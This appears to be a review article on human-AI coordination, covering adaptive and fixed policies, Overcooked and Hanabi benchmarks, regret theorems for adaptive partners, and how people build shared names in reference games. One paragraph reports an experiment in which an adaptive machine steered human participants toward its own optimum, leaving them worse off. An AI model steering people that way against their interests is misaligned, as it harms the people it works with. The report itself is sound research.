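# Adapting to Individual Human Partners versus Generalising across Partners in Human-AI Coordination

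## What it means to adapt to one partner or to generalise across many

Human-AI coordination is the study of how a person and an AI system can work on a shared task when the success of each one's actions depends on what the other does. The AI system may be a player in a cooperative game, a robot or a software assistant. Its designers have to decide how far it should change its behaviour to suit its current partner, and how far it should rely on behaviour that works with most people.

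Suppose two cooks are carrying onions and plates around a kitchen counter, in a corridor only one person wide. They never collide if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but if they walk in opposite directions, one of them has to back up. Walking clockwise is a *convention*, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it.

If one of the cooks is a robot, its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard notation for the simplest case, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in the current state $s$. This is a *fixed policy*. The robot sees where the other cook is standing and can step aside, but it keeps no record of the partner, so it responds to the tenth collision as it did to the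 first. An *adaptive policy* has the form $\pi(a \mid \tau)$, where $\tau$ is the history of what the robot has observed and done, so its actions depend on how the present partner has behaved. After two collisions with someone who always walks anticlockwise, a robot with an adaptive policy can start walking anticlockwise too.

Reacting to a partner is therefore not enough to make a policy adaptive, although researchers often use the word that way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent for this sort of kitchen and noticed that it tended to fit in with the person's choice of route when carrying onions. They called this adaptivity, but the agent's input was the current state of the kitchen, and they described the deployed agent as static and left adaptation during play for future work. The current state also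 reflects some of the past, so even a robot without memory can infer something about what its partner has been doing from a pot with two onions in it.

### The rules of Overcooked

The kitchen in these experiments is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Carroll and colleagues built it, and many later studies use it or a version based on it. Two players move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points, which the players share. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with the square it faces, so the players cannot talk to each other. The original experiments scored teams over 400 time steps.

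The original game has five kitchens, and the difficulty differs from one to the next:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the players easily bump into each other.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts each player closer to a different part of the job, so that a good division of labour matters.
- *Coordination Ring* is the circular corridor of the two cooks.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the players, and neither can serve a soup alone.
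- *Counter Circuit* rewards players who think of passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them round.

In Coordination Ring, agents that had trained only with other agents usually expected one direction of travel for a given part of the task. They kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way.

Later versions of the game add choices. In the version used in *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), each dish needs one ingredient from each player and there are three possible recipes, so the choice of recipe is itself a convention. *NestRL* defines two conventions as incompatible if the players fail to solve the game when one follows the first convention and the other follows the second. In this game, that happens when one player has put a potato on the plate and the other is holding lettuce.

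### Training for many partners and remembering the present one

Whether designers trained an agent for many partners is a separate question from whether the agent uses its current partner's history, though discussions of "adaptive" AI often conflate the two. An agent can train with a large *training population*, a set of simulated partners meant to prepare it for strangers, and still keep no record of any partner. An agent that has a memory may have encountered only one partner.

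Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, built agents for three of the four combinations. Their simulated partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup, and the agent could order its partner to do either job, so good orders depended on the partner. Some agents were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state between steps and so can retain information about what a partner has done.

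| | No record of the present partner | Can use the present partner's history |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with one partner** | The agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with copies of itself, which saw only the current state | The recurrent network that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained with a single constant partner |
| **Trained with many partners** | The memoryless network that Mon-Williams and colleagues used for comparison | The recurrent network that they trained with partners of varying speeds |

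The recurrent network that had trained with many partners beat the other two agents when paired with partners whose combinations of speeds were new to it, and its partners spent more of their time on the job they were faster at. Mon-Williams and colleagues then repeated the comparison with partners who varied in competence and with "blind" agents, which perceived only their own square and what they were holding. The agent with memory and varied training averaged 9.43 soups per episode, the one with memory and a single training partner 5.8, and the one without memory 1.08. The 1.08 probably overstates the value of remembering a partner, since a blind agent without memory also loses track of the kitchen. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence, because both agents had a memory and only their training partners differed.

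Even with memory and varied training, an agent may not learn an adaptive policy. It may instead learn what Biswas and colleagues call a *conformant policy*, which lets it do reasonably well across partners without identifying the *partner type*, the category of strategy, skill or preference a partner belongs to. The term comes from automated planning, where a conformant plan reaches its goal whatever the unknown starting conditions are. For example, a robot that always waits at the corner until the corridor is clear gets past both clockwise and anticlockwise cooks without having to find out which one it has met. It is slower than the *best response* to either cook, meaning the policy that scores highest with that partner.

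This seems to be a common result of training. Agents are often trained as the best response to a whole population of simulated partners, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that this tends to produce a static generalist. While setting up their experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues similarly found that when they made their agent faster, it converged on a policy that did not depend on the partner's properties, since it was under less pressure to model the partner. They also trained a version that met the full range of partners but could not give orders. Its memory contained less information about partners' speeds than the memory of the agent that had trained with only one partner.

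An agent can therefore have a high average score with strangers while ignoring who they are. To tell whether an agent adapts to its partner, an experimenter has to change the partner, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### How long the record lasts

Adaptive policies also differ in how much shared experience they draw on. Some adapt within a single task. Halfway through a 600-step episode, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the agent's partner with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent, which had trained with such swaps, moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production rose again.

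Other systems adapt from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues had the same pair play rounds of five episodes, so that what happened with the first dish could inform the choice of recipe for the second. Improving with a new partner after a little experience like this is called *few-shot coordination*. The time scale affects what a method needs to work. Among the earlier systems that *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* reviews, PECAN estimates a partner's skill level from previous episodes, while MESH compares the partner's most recent actions with a library of strategies and can adjust before the first episode ends.

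Over months, an assistant that stores a user's preferences will meet that user in many different tasks, and has to work out which parts of its record still apply. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) usefully distinguishes the skills of a task from the conventions partners share. Skills carry over to new partners, so someone who can dribble a basketball can do so in any team. Conventions carry over to new tasks with the same partner, as when a raised hand still means "pass me the ball". What the robot cook has learned about one colleague's preferred direction is therefore worth keeping if the two of them move to another kitchen, but is of little use if the colleague leaves.

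People also change, and *mutual adaptation* occurs when each side changes in response to the other. It can fail if the robot switches to anticlockwise to suit the person just as the person switches to clockwise to suit the robot, so that they collide again. Biswas and colleagues point out that if a robot treats the person as unchanging, its actions may cause the person to change further, so that the pair never settles on a convention.

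### Self-play, cross-play and work with strangers

Training a cooperative agent takes the fewest resources with *self-play*, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. *Cross-play* tests it with separately trained partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a very small game to show why self-play and cross-play scores can differ so much. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, the agent settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores a perfect 1 with its copy. But those nine levers are indistinguishable, so two agents trained separately match only one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. Two strangers who both reason this way will choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one of its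 kind, and score 0.9.

The same thing happens in larger games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces published scores for Overcooked V2, a successor to the original game in which scores can be negative. In one kitchen where partners have to settle on a convention as they play, self-play agents averaged 145 with the partners they had trained with and −81 with agents from other training runs. The second figure is a cross-play score, which comes from pairing agents from different runs of the same algorithm. Chirra and colleagues caution that a low cross-play score rules an agent out as a partner for strangers, but a high one does not show that it will work with people.

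Two research fields study coordination with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a new partner from the first encounter. Hu and colleagues imagine designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, who build their agents independently and cannot agree on conventions beforehand. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the older and broader problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it by three assumptions: the agent could not coordinate with its teammates in advance, it cannot control how they behave, and they all share a common objective, though some may also have private aims. The survey classes zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every teammate receives the same reward.

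For Hu and colleagues, ad hoc teamwork typically involves learning about others during the interaction, while pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time to update a policy fixed in training. Mirsky and colleagues, however, allow an ad hoc agent's policy to be static or adaptable. In more recent work, Chirra and colleagues agree that existing zero-shot methods adopt fixed strategies, but some of their own agents' policies adapt. These agents are large language models that write a policy as a program, test it by self-play and revise it, and some of the resulting programs form conventions with a stranger during the game. "Zero-shot" is therefore best read as describing how much practice a pair has had. *Generalisation across partners* means performing well with partners never met in training, and it likewise does not specify whether the policy is adaptive.

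### The rules of Hanabi

Overcooked tests whether partners can divide the work and stay out of each other's way, while Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, tests whether they can understand each other. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed Hanabi as a benchmark for AI.

The 50 cards come in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. On a turn a player does one of three things:

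- *Give a hint*: name a colour or a rank and point out all the cards of that kind in a teammate's hand. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- *Discard a card*, which recovers a token.
- *Play a card*. If it is not the next one its stack needs, the team loses one of three lives.

The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores nothing if it loses its third life. Some studies, such as *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), use only the two-player game, in which each player holds five cards.

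Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play. Good teams therefore also infer meaning from which hint a player chooses. If your partner points out a single red card, the most likely reason is that you can play it now. Other conventions are simply agreed on. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives the example of discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest. Experienced players often agree on a published set of conventions before they start, a practice that Chirra and colleagues say the usual zero-shot set-up does not account for.

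Self-play also produces conventions, but they are strange. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. In Bard and colleagues' 2019 experiments, agents trained with one learning method scored 22.73 points in two-player self-play, but teams that mixed agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero.

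A Hanabi player has to remember past hints to know anything about its own hand, but it can do so without learning anything about its partner. SmartBot, a hand-written program that Bard and colleagues tested, tracks what every player could have inferred so far, assuming that they all play as SmartBot does. With a different kind of partner, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible value.

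### Predictability and legibility

Coordination also depends on how well the person understands the agent's behaviour. *Predictability* is how well a person can foresee what the agent will do next. *Legibility* is how quickly and correctly a person can infer the agent's goal from its actions, which later experiments measure in moving robots. The two can conflict. Suppose the robot cook walks straight up the middle of a room and turns only at the end towards one of two pots. Someone who already knows which pot it is heading for can foresee every step, but anyone else has to wait until it turns to find out. If the robot instead swings wide to the left from the start, its goal is soon obvious, but people would not have expected the detour.

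Gary Klein and co-authors argued in 2004 that adaptation might reduce predictability. In their account, people acting jointly need an agreement, often tacit, to work together, the ability to predict and redirect one another, and common ground, which is their shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* later adopted much of this analysis. It counts teammates' habits and ways of working as part of common ground, and repeats the warning that more adaptable automation might be less predictable.

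Klein and co-authors also suggested that the more a system takes the initiative in adapting to its operator's style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in return, because the system's changes are confusing. If a cook has just learned that the robot goes clockwise, that knowledge is no use to her when the robot adapts to her old habits and goes the other way. If this keeps happening, she may stop trying to learn its habits and just wait for it to pass. This was an argument, not an experimental result, though researchers have since tested parts of it with card games and adaptive menus. A system with a fixed policy can also be unpredictable. The flight management system of commercial jets, one of the 2004 paper's own examples, did not adapt to individual pilots, but it still left them wondering what it was doing and what it would do next.

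The same paper describes two ways human organisations make their members predictable. Skilled teams rely on shared knowledge and private coordination habits, built up over long experience together. Bureaucracies with high turnover cannot count on that experience, so they use explicit procedures designed in advance. These procedures generalise across partners, since a newcomer can follow them on the first day. The private habits come from adapting to particular people, and in a settled team they make behaviour easier to predict. The confusion described in the warning about adaptive machines should therefore be worst while the system is still changing, and for anyone who was not there when the habits formed.

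## What theory shows about the value and limits of adapting

A small game shows how much adapting to a partner can be worth. A person and an AI play ten rounds. In each round both choose convention A or convention B at the same moment, without talking, and the pair scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. 70% of people start with A, so the AI starts with A too. After a match, both sides keep the convention that worked. The expected score then depends on what they do after a mismatch:

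| After a mismatch | Score if the person starts with A (70%) | Score if the person starts with B (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side changes | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Only one side switches | 10 | 9 | 9.7 |
| Both sides switch every time | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Each side switches with probability one half | 10 | about 8 | about 9.4 |

If neither side changes, the pair scores in every round or in none, so the expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0. If just one side switches after the first mismatch, the pair loses only that round, and the expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. If both switch, the AI moves to B as the person moves to A, so they still mismatch in every later round and the expected score is again 7.0.

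Switching at random breaks the deadlock. The pair matches as soon as exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability 1/2 in each round, so a pair that started apart is still apart in round $k$ with probability $(1/2)^{k-1}$. On average, such a pair misses 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 ≈ 2 rounds and scores about 8. The expected score over all pairs is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

With only one round, every row of the table gives 0.7, because the AI has to choose before it has seen the person do anything and can use only its knowledge of people in general. Over $n$ rounds, one-sided adaptation adds $0.3(n-1)$ points. This gain shrinks when people are more alike. If 95% of them started with A, a fixed policy would already score 9.5 out of ten, and adapting could add only 0.45.

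### When both sides adapt

The 9.7 does not depend on which side switches. An AI with a fixed policy also scores 9.7 if people adapt to it.

Suppose the person switches after a mismatch with probability $q$. If the AI also switches, they match in the next round with probability $1-q$. If it stays, they match with probability $q$. The AI should switch when $q$ is below one half and stay when $q$ is above it. With people who switch 90% of the time, an AI that always switches averages about 8.0 points over ten rounds, and one that never switches averages about 9.7. The AI needs a value for $q$ by the second round, before it has observed how this person reacts to a mismatch, so even the decision whether to adapt depends on knowledge of people in general.

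Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) studied the same deadlock in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, comparing it to two pedestrians who keep stepping sideways into each other's path. They proved that with two options, no rule can guarantee a match in any number of rounds if both players follow it. Staying or switching with equal probability is the only rule that minimises the expected time to match, which is two rounds if the first choices are also random. Three options are easier because players who miss in the first round can both move to the option neither has tried, and so are certain to match in the second. Kuusisto and Rönnholm also note that two computers using the same pseudorandom number generator might switch in the same rounds and never match.

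These results cover only rules that treat the two players alike. A person and an AI are easy to tell apart, so they can use a convention that the AI always adapts, or that it never does. If both know the convention, they fail to coordinate at most once.

Players who keep longer records can get stuck in the same way. In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules, a player counts how often the partner has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. Suppose the AI and the person both use this rule, and the AI starts with A and the person with B. After the first round, the AI has seen only B and the person only A, so both switch. After the second, each has seen one A and one B. If they respond to a tie by repeating their last action, they fail to match again, then both switch again, and this cycle continues without a match. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent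 Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes miscoordination as a general problem for fictitious play, particularly when both players use it, and lists randomisation and tie-breaking rules as partial remedies.

The speed of adaptation can also matter. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked 20 people to move a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden action of a machine that was trying to reduce a different quantity. When the machine adapted slowly, play settled near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone. When it adapted fast, play moved to a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome expected if the person chooses first and the machine then makes its best response, and people did better. *Effect of Adaptation Rate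 and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) reports the same shift in simulations.

In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, with 20 different people, the machine tried out pairs of slightly different policies and kept moving towards the one that better served its own objective. Play ended near the machine's optimum and left the people worse off, although they were responding well to the bar they saw. An adaptive machine can therefore steer people as well as accommodate them. Steering benefited the machine here because its objective partly conflicted with the person's. In the ten-round game the score is shared, and the only difficulty is timing.

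### Regret when the partner reacts

In the cases discussed so far, the AI has known roughly how people respond to a mismatch. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) examines what an AI can guarantee without such knowledge. In its set-up, two players repeat the same game without end. The AI knows the payoffs but not its partner's strategy, which can depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

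They judge the AI by its *adaptive regret*, which is how much more it would have earned per round if it had followed the best of a given set of strategies from the start:

$$R(\pi,\phi)=\max_{e\in E}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's strategy, $\phi$ is the partner's, and $V$ is the AI's expected payoff per round, averaged over unlimited time. $E$ is the set of alternatives, for example "always play A" and "always play B". (Adaptation regret, which researchers have measured in Hanabi, is something else.)

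The older measure, *external regret*, assumes that the partner would have done the same whatever the AI did. In the ten-round game where both sides keep switching and never match, the person's recorded choices are B, A, B, A and so on. Against that record, "always play B" would have matched in five of the ten rounds, so the external regret is 0.5 per round. But if the AI had played B from the start, the pair would have matched in the first round and the person would have stayed with B. They would then have matched in all ten rounds, so the regret is 1 per round when it takes the person's reactions into account.

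Some partners make regret unavoidable. Loftin and Oliehoek give an example with these payoffs:

| | Partner plays $b^1$ | Partner plays $b^2$ | Partner plays $b^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI plays $a^1$** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **AI plays $a^2$** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays $b^1$ as long as the AI plays $a^1$, but switches permanently to $b^3$ if the AI ever plays $a^2$. Another does the reverse, playing $b^2$ until the AI first plays $a^1$. Game theorists call these *grim-trigger* strategies. An AI that knew which partner it had could earn 2 per round with either. No strategy earns 2 with both, because whichever action the AI plays first would make one of the two partners switch. The best it can guarantee is 1.5, by choosing $a^1$ or $a^2$ at random and staying with it, so its regret is 0.5 with each partner.

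The AI learns about its present partner too late for the information to help here, but it would benefit from knowing how common each kind of partner is. If 70% of partners were of the first kind, always playing $a^1$ would earn 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 on average, though only 1 with the remaining 30%.

### Flexible and open-ended partners

Loftin and Oliehoek accept that permanent punishment may seem unrealistic between partners who want to cooperate, though they think someone might well retreat to a safe option after a bad start. They therefore ask whether the AI can do better if its partner always forgives mistakes, and distinguish two degrees of forgiveness.

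A partner is *flexible* if the AI can find out how well an action works with that partner by trying it for a number of rounds that does not depend on what happened before. Formally, each action $e$ has a long-run payoff $\mu_e$, and from any history, the average payoff over $s$ rounds of playing $e$ is expected to differ from $\mu_e$ by at most $cs^{-r}$, for some constants $c$ and $r>1/4$. The person who switches after every mismatch in the ten-round game is flexible, because the AI has to keep to a convention for only one round before the person joins it. In 2003, de Farias and Megiddo published an algorithm that tries out strategies for increasingly long stretches of time. With flexible partners, it guarantees that the AI has no adaptive regret in the long run.

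A partner who uses fictitious play, a fairly ordinary way to learn, is not flexible. Suppose that the AI plays $a^1$ for 100 rounds in the game above and then tries $a^2$. The partner gives all past rounds equal weight, so it does not move to $b^2$ until the AI has played $a^2$ more than 100 times. A trial of 50 rounds would earn nothing, so $a^2$ would seem worthless even though it would earn 2 per round in the long run. After 1,000 rounds of $a^1$, the trial would need more than 1,000 rounds, so no fixed trial length is always enough.

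An *open-ended* partner need only forgive eventually, so that if the AI commits to an action forever, its long-run average payoff is the same whatever happened before. Every flexible partner is open-ended, and so is a partner who uses fictitious play in a fully cooperative game. A grim-trigger partner is neither flexible nor open-ended.

### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem shows that eventual forgiveness is not enough. For any number of actions $N \geq 3$, there is a game in which, whatever learning algorithm the AI uses, some open-ended partner leaves it with an adaptive regret of at least

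$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2$$

where $\delta$ is a free parameter that can be as close to zero as one likes. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the bound is ½ × (1/3)² ≈ 0.06 for three actions and ½ × (8/10)² = 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 in very large games. These figures are slightly generous to the AI, since a tighter inequality one line earlier in the proof gives about 0.08 and 0.36. With two actions the bound is zero, so the theorem has nothing to say about the ten-round game.

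The proof uses a game in which the pair scores 1 if both choose the same one of $N$ actions and 0 otherwise. It constructs a partner to suit each kind of learner:

- *Learners that eventually settle on one action.* The partner starts by acting at random, which teaches the AI nothing. By some round the AI has almost certainly settled, and there must be at least one action that it had no more than a $1/N$ chance of settling on. From then on, the partner matches that action whenever the AI has just played it, and otherwise goes on acting at random. The AI could score 1 per round by moving there, but it has stopped looking and usually scores $1/N$.
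- *Learners that never stop trying alternatives.* The partner knows the AI's algorithm, so it can work out how long the AI is likely to stay with its current action. It acts at random for that long and would match the action from then on, but the AI has nearly always moved away by then. Any action would have worked if the AI had only stuck with it.

Some algorithms eventually stop searching with some probability and otherwise search forever. For these, the proof uses whichever of the two partners makes the algorithm perform worse, which gives the weaker combined bound.

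An AI that is failing to coordinate with its partner cannot always determine whether it is using the wrong convention or has not waited long enough.

The theorem also applies to fixed policies, so it is not an argument for them. An AI that always plays the same action has settled on that action before the first round. In the matching game, its regret is 1, the largest possible, if its partner always plays a different action, whereas an adaptive AI would soon learn to match that partner.

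The theorem also concerns the worst partner for each algorithm and does not show how common such partners are. The constructed partners spend long stretches acting at random, which no one trying to earn a shared score would do. The analysis leaves out the partner's own payoffs. For some algorithms, no computer program could carry out the constructed partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable algorithm could avoid regret with every computable open-ended partner.

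Finally, regret here is an average over unlimited time, so the first ten rounds, or even the first million, do not affect it. An AI could have no adaptive regret and still fail throughout any session a person would sit through.

### Assuming that partners adapt rationally

Loftin and Oliehoek propose ruling out the troublesome partners by assuming that people adapt for a reason. In one version, a partner uses the simplest strategy that does best given its beliefs about the AI. A partner who is sure that the AI will always play $a^1$ would not use a grim trigger, since always playing $b^1$ earns as much and is simpler. In the other version, partners differ in how deeply they reason. Those at the lowest level do not adapt, those at the next level adapt to partners who don't, and so on.

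The first follow-up, *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023), used a different definition. It calls a group of agents socially intelligent if each member is a competent learner and any two members do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium of the game. In the stricter version of the definition, a competent learner is one whose external regret stays small with any partner. Such agents are not hard to build, since they can follow an agreed convention and fall back on a learning rule if their regret passes a threshold.

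Even when the members of a group are rational and cooperate well with each other, an AI from outside the group may fail to cooperate with them. Loftin and colleagues observe that the members could open every game with a "secret code", an arbitrary sequence of moves, and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong. A newcomer has no way to know the code. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) used this idea to prove that these two conditions do not ensure zero-shot coordination.

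In the next version of the problem, the AI watches members of the group play each other beforehand. If the partners can punish a wrong opening without limit, the AI may need to have seen about as many different openings as are possible. When two players each have two actions, there are four combinations per round, so a five-round opening has 4⁵ = 1,024 possibilities.

If the partners are competent learners, the AI has to learn by imitation only how the opening phase of the game goes. It imitates a typical member of the population for long enough to be accepted and to learn what this partner wants. Then it commits to a strategy chosen so that a partner who responds well to it earns about as much as before. In a 100-round game with two actions per player, there are about a million possible histories of the first ten rounds, compared with about 10⁶⁰ of the whole game. This strategy combines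 both approaches to coordination, because the AI learns from many people and adapts briefly to one, then stays fixed while the partner adapts to it.

Another line of theory assumes that each side forms beliefs about the other and updates them during play. Loftin and Oliehoek had objected that this approach is circular, because the AI's initial beliefs must give some probability to the partner's true strategy. That strategy depends on the partner's beliefs about the AI, which depend in turn on the AI's own beliefs. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) showed that this circularity can be resolved in principle by constructing idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. These agents' initial beliefs cover every computable world as well as worlds containing agents like themselves.

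Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, assumed that the condition on initial beliefs holds and studied agents more like language models, which do not always choose the best action given their beliefs. Kang proved that in a broad class of endlessly repeated games, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Their behaviour is then stable, but not necessarily good. If matching on A scores 2 and matching on B scores 1, a pair stuck on B is in equilibrium, because neither agent gains by switching alone.

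It may help more to assume that partners forget. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that if a partner can remember everything, the AI's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Limiting the partner to a short memory does not solve this, because the grim-trigger partner can keep up its punishment for ever just by remembering that it played $b^3$ in the previous round. The assumption therefore has to be that the effect of old events fades.

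One algorithm from Liu and colleagues brings average regret as close to zero as desired if the partner looks back a fixed number of rounds, changes strategy slowly and always has some chance of choosing any action. The partner's occasional random moves are enough to end a grudge. However, the algorithm uses the partner's full strategy from each past round, including what the partner would have done after events that never happened, whereas an AI working with a person sees only what the person did.

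In tasks where the situation changes, such as cooking in Overcooked, even a partner with a short memory and a fixed way of responding can be hard to learn about. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies such tasks using *policy regret*, which also counts the partner's reactions but over a limited time. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) explains that a short memory ought to help because, if a partner's response depends only on the AI's last $m$ policies, the AI can hold one policy for $m$ episodes and see the settled response. But the 2024 paper proves that even with $m=1$ and a fixed response rule, the AI's total regret can grow with the number of policies available to it. A task with 20 situations and two possible actions in each has more than a million fixed policies. An AI cannot try them all on one person, so it needs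 some information about people before it starts.

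## How people combine knowledge of one partner with knowledge of people in general

People face the same difficulty when they start working with a stranger, and they begin with what they expect of people in general, then revise it as they get to know this person. Psychologists have studied this mainly with *reference games*, in which a speaker describes one of several abstract shapes and a listener has to pick it out. The shapes are usually tangrams, which are silhouettes built from triangles and other simple pieces. Tangrams have no accepted names, and one person may see a dancer where another sees a ghost, so each pair has to form its own conventions about what to call them.

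### How pairs invent names

*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed the games of 83 pairs who played online through a chat box. Each pair saw twelve tangrams, and each tangram came up six times. After every trial, the speaker learned which shape the listener had clicked, and the listener learned which one was right.

Descriptions shrink quickly in games like this. In a classic example from the 1960s, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini". A pair can get down to one or two words in as few as three repetitions.

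How much speakers shorten their descriptions depends on the listener. In the 2019 data, speakers shortened a shape's description more after the listener had chosen correctly than after a mistake, and this effect was limited to that shape and did not extend to the next one. In the first round, 75% of listeners sent at least one message, often a question, compared with 4% in the last. Words that the speaker had first used for only one shape were the most likely to remain in its final name. Over the game, each pair's names became more stable, while the names used by different pairs became less alike.

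### What happens when the partner changes

In 1992, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark had speakers complete six rounds with one listener, then replaced that listener with someone who had not heard the names. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. If people treat names as private to a pair, it is unclear how a whole community comes to share them.

In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) studied this question with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn. Each game with a partner had 16 trials, with each of four tangrams appearing four times. The players swapped roles after each round. They could identify their current partner by a coloured avatar, and they saw a notice on a waiting screen before meeting a new one.

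The analysis measured description length on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, the estimates are:

- With the same partner, descriptions became about 17% shorter per round, or about 43% shorter by the fourth round.
- When the partner changed, they became about 54% longer.
- The first description of a shape for each new partner was about 18% shorter than the first one for the partner before.

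*Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report of the same experiment, also covers listeners' accuracy, which followed the same pattern. Accuracy rose within each partnership, dropped when the partner changed, and started a little higher with each new partner, although the drop was only just statistically significant.

Names also spread through each group. Hawkins and colleagues checked whether two people's descriptions of the same shape shared at least one content word. Agreement between current partners was high throughout the experiment. Agreement between group members who were not currently playing each other rose over time, so each group was developing a common vocabulary even though its members only talked in pairs.

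### The hierarchical model

The explanation that Hawkins and colleagues propose is a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which represents beliefs about individuals and beliefs about the community they come from, and updates both using the rules of probability. It works as follows:

1. Each partner $k$ has a personal vocabulary $\phi_k$, which determines what each word means to that partner. The speaker does not know $\phi_k$ but considers some vocabularies more likely than others.
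2. Personal vocabularies come from a community distribution $\Theta$, which describes what people usually mean by a word and how much they differ. The speaker is uncertain about this too.
3. The speaker observes data $D_k$, meaning the words this partner used and the shapes they chose, and updates both beliefs together:

$$P(\phi_k,\Theta \mid D_k)\propto P(D_k\mid\phi_k)\,P(\phi_k\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

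4. With the same partner, the speaker relies on the new beliefs about $\phi_k$. With a stranger, the speaker starts from the new beliefs about $\Theta$.

The first term on the right-hand side is how well a vocabulary explains this partner's behaviour, the second is how common that vocabulary would be in a given community, and the third is how plausible that community was to begin with.

If a new colleague calls one of the shapes "skater", we can be much more confident that he will understand the name next time, but only slightly more confident that other people will, because the name could be a quirk of his. If the next two colleagues also say "skater", the name is probably not a quirk.

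The 2020 version of the model, which represents how strongly a word applies to a shape as a number, can be used to calculate how fast this happens. Partners' numbers vary around the community average with a variance of 1, and the speaker's initial uncertainty about that average also has a variance of 1. If she learns one partner's usage perfectly, her best guess about the next partner therefore moves halfway from her original expectation towards that usage. After two partners who agree, it has moved two-thirds of the way, and after three, three-quarters.

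The model also explains why first descriptions are long. In one simulation, the speaker thinks that each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the right shape to the listener. A single word would mislead the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker uses two, there is a 30% chance that both are right and only a 20% chance that both are wrong. In the remaining 50% of cases they contradict each other and the listener learns nothing, which is better than being misled. As the speaker becomes surer of what the words mean to this listener, the second word is no longer worth typing.

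Hawkins and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones. One pools all partners, so the speaker has a single vocabulary for everyone. The other treats partners as unrelated, so nothing the speaker learns about one applies to the next.

| | All partners pooled | Partners unrelated | Hierarchical model | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Descriptions when the partner changes** | Stay short | Return to their original length | Become longer | Became longer |
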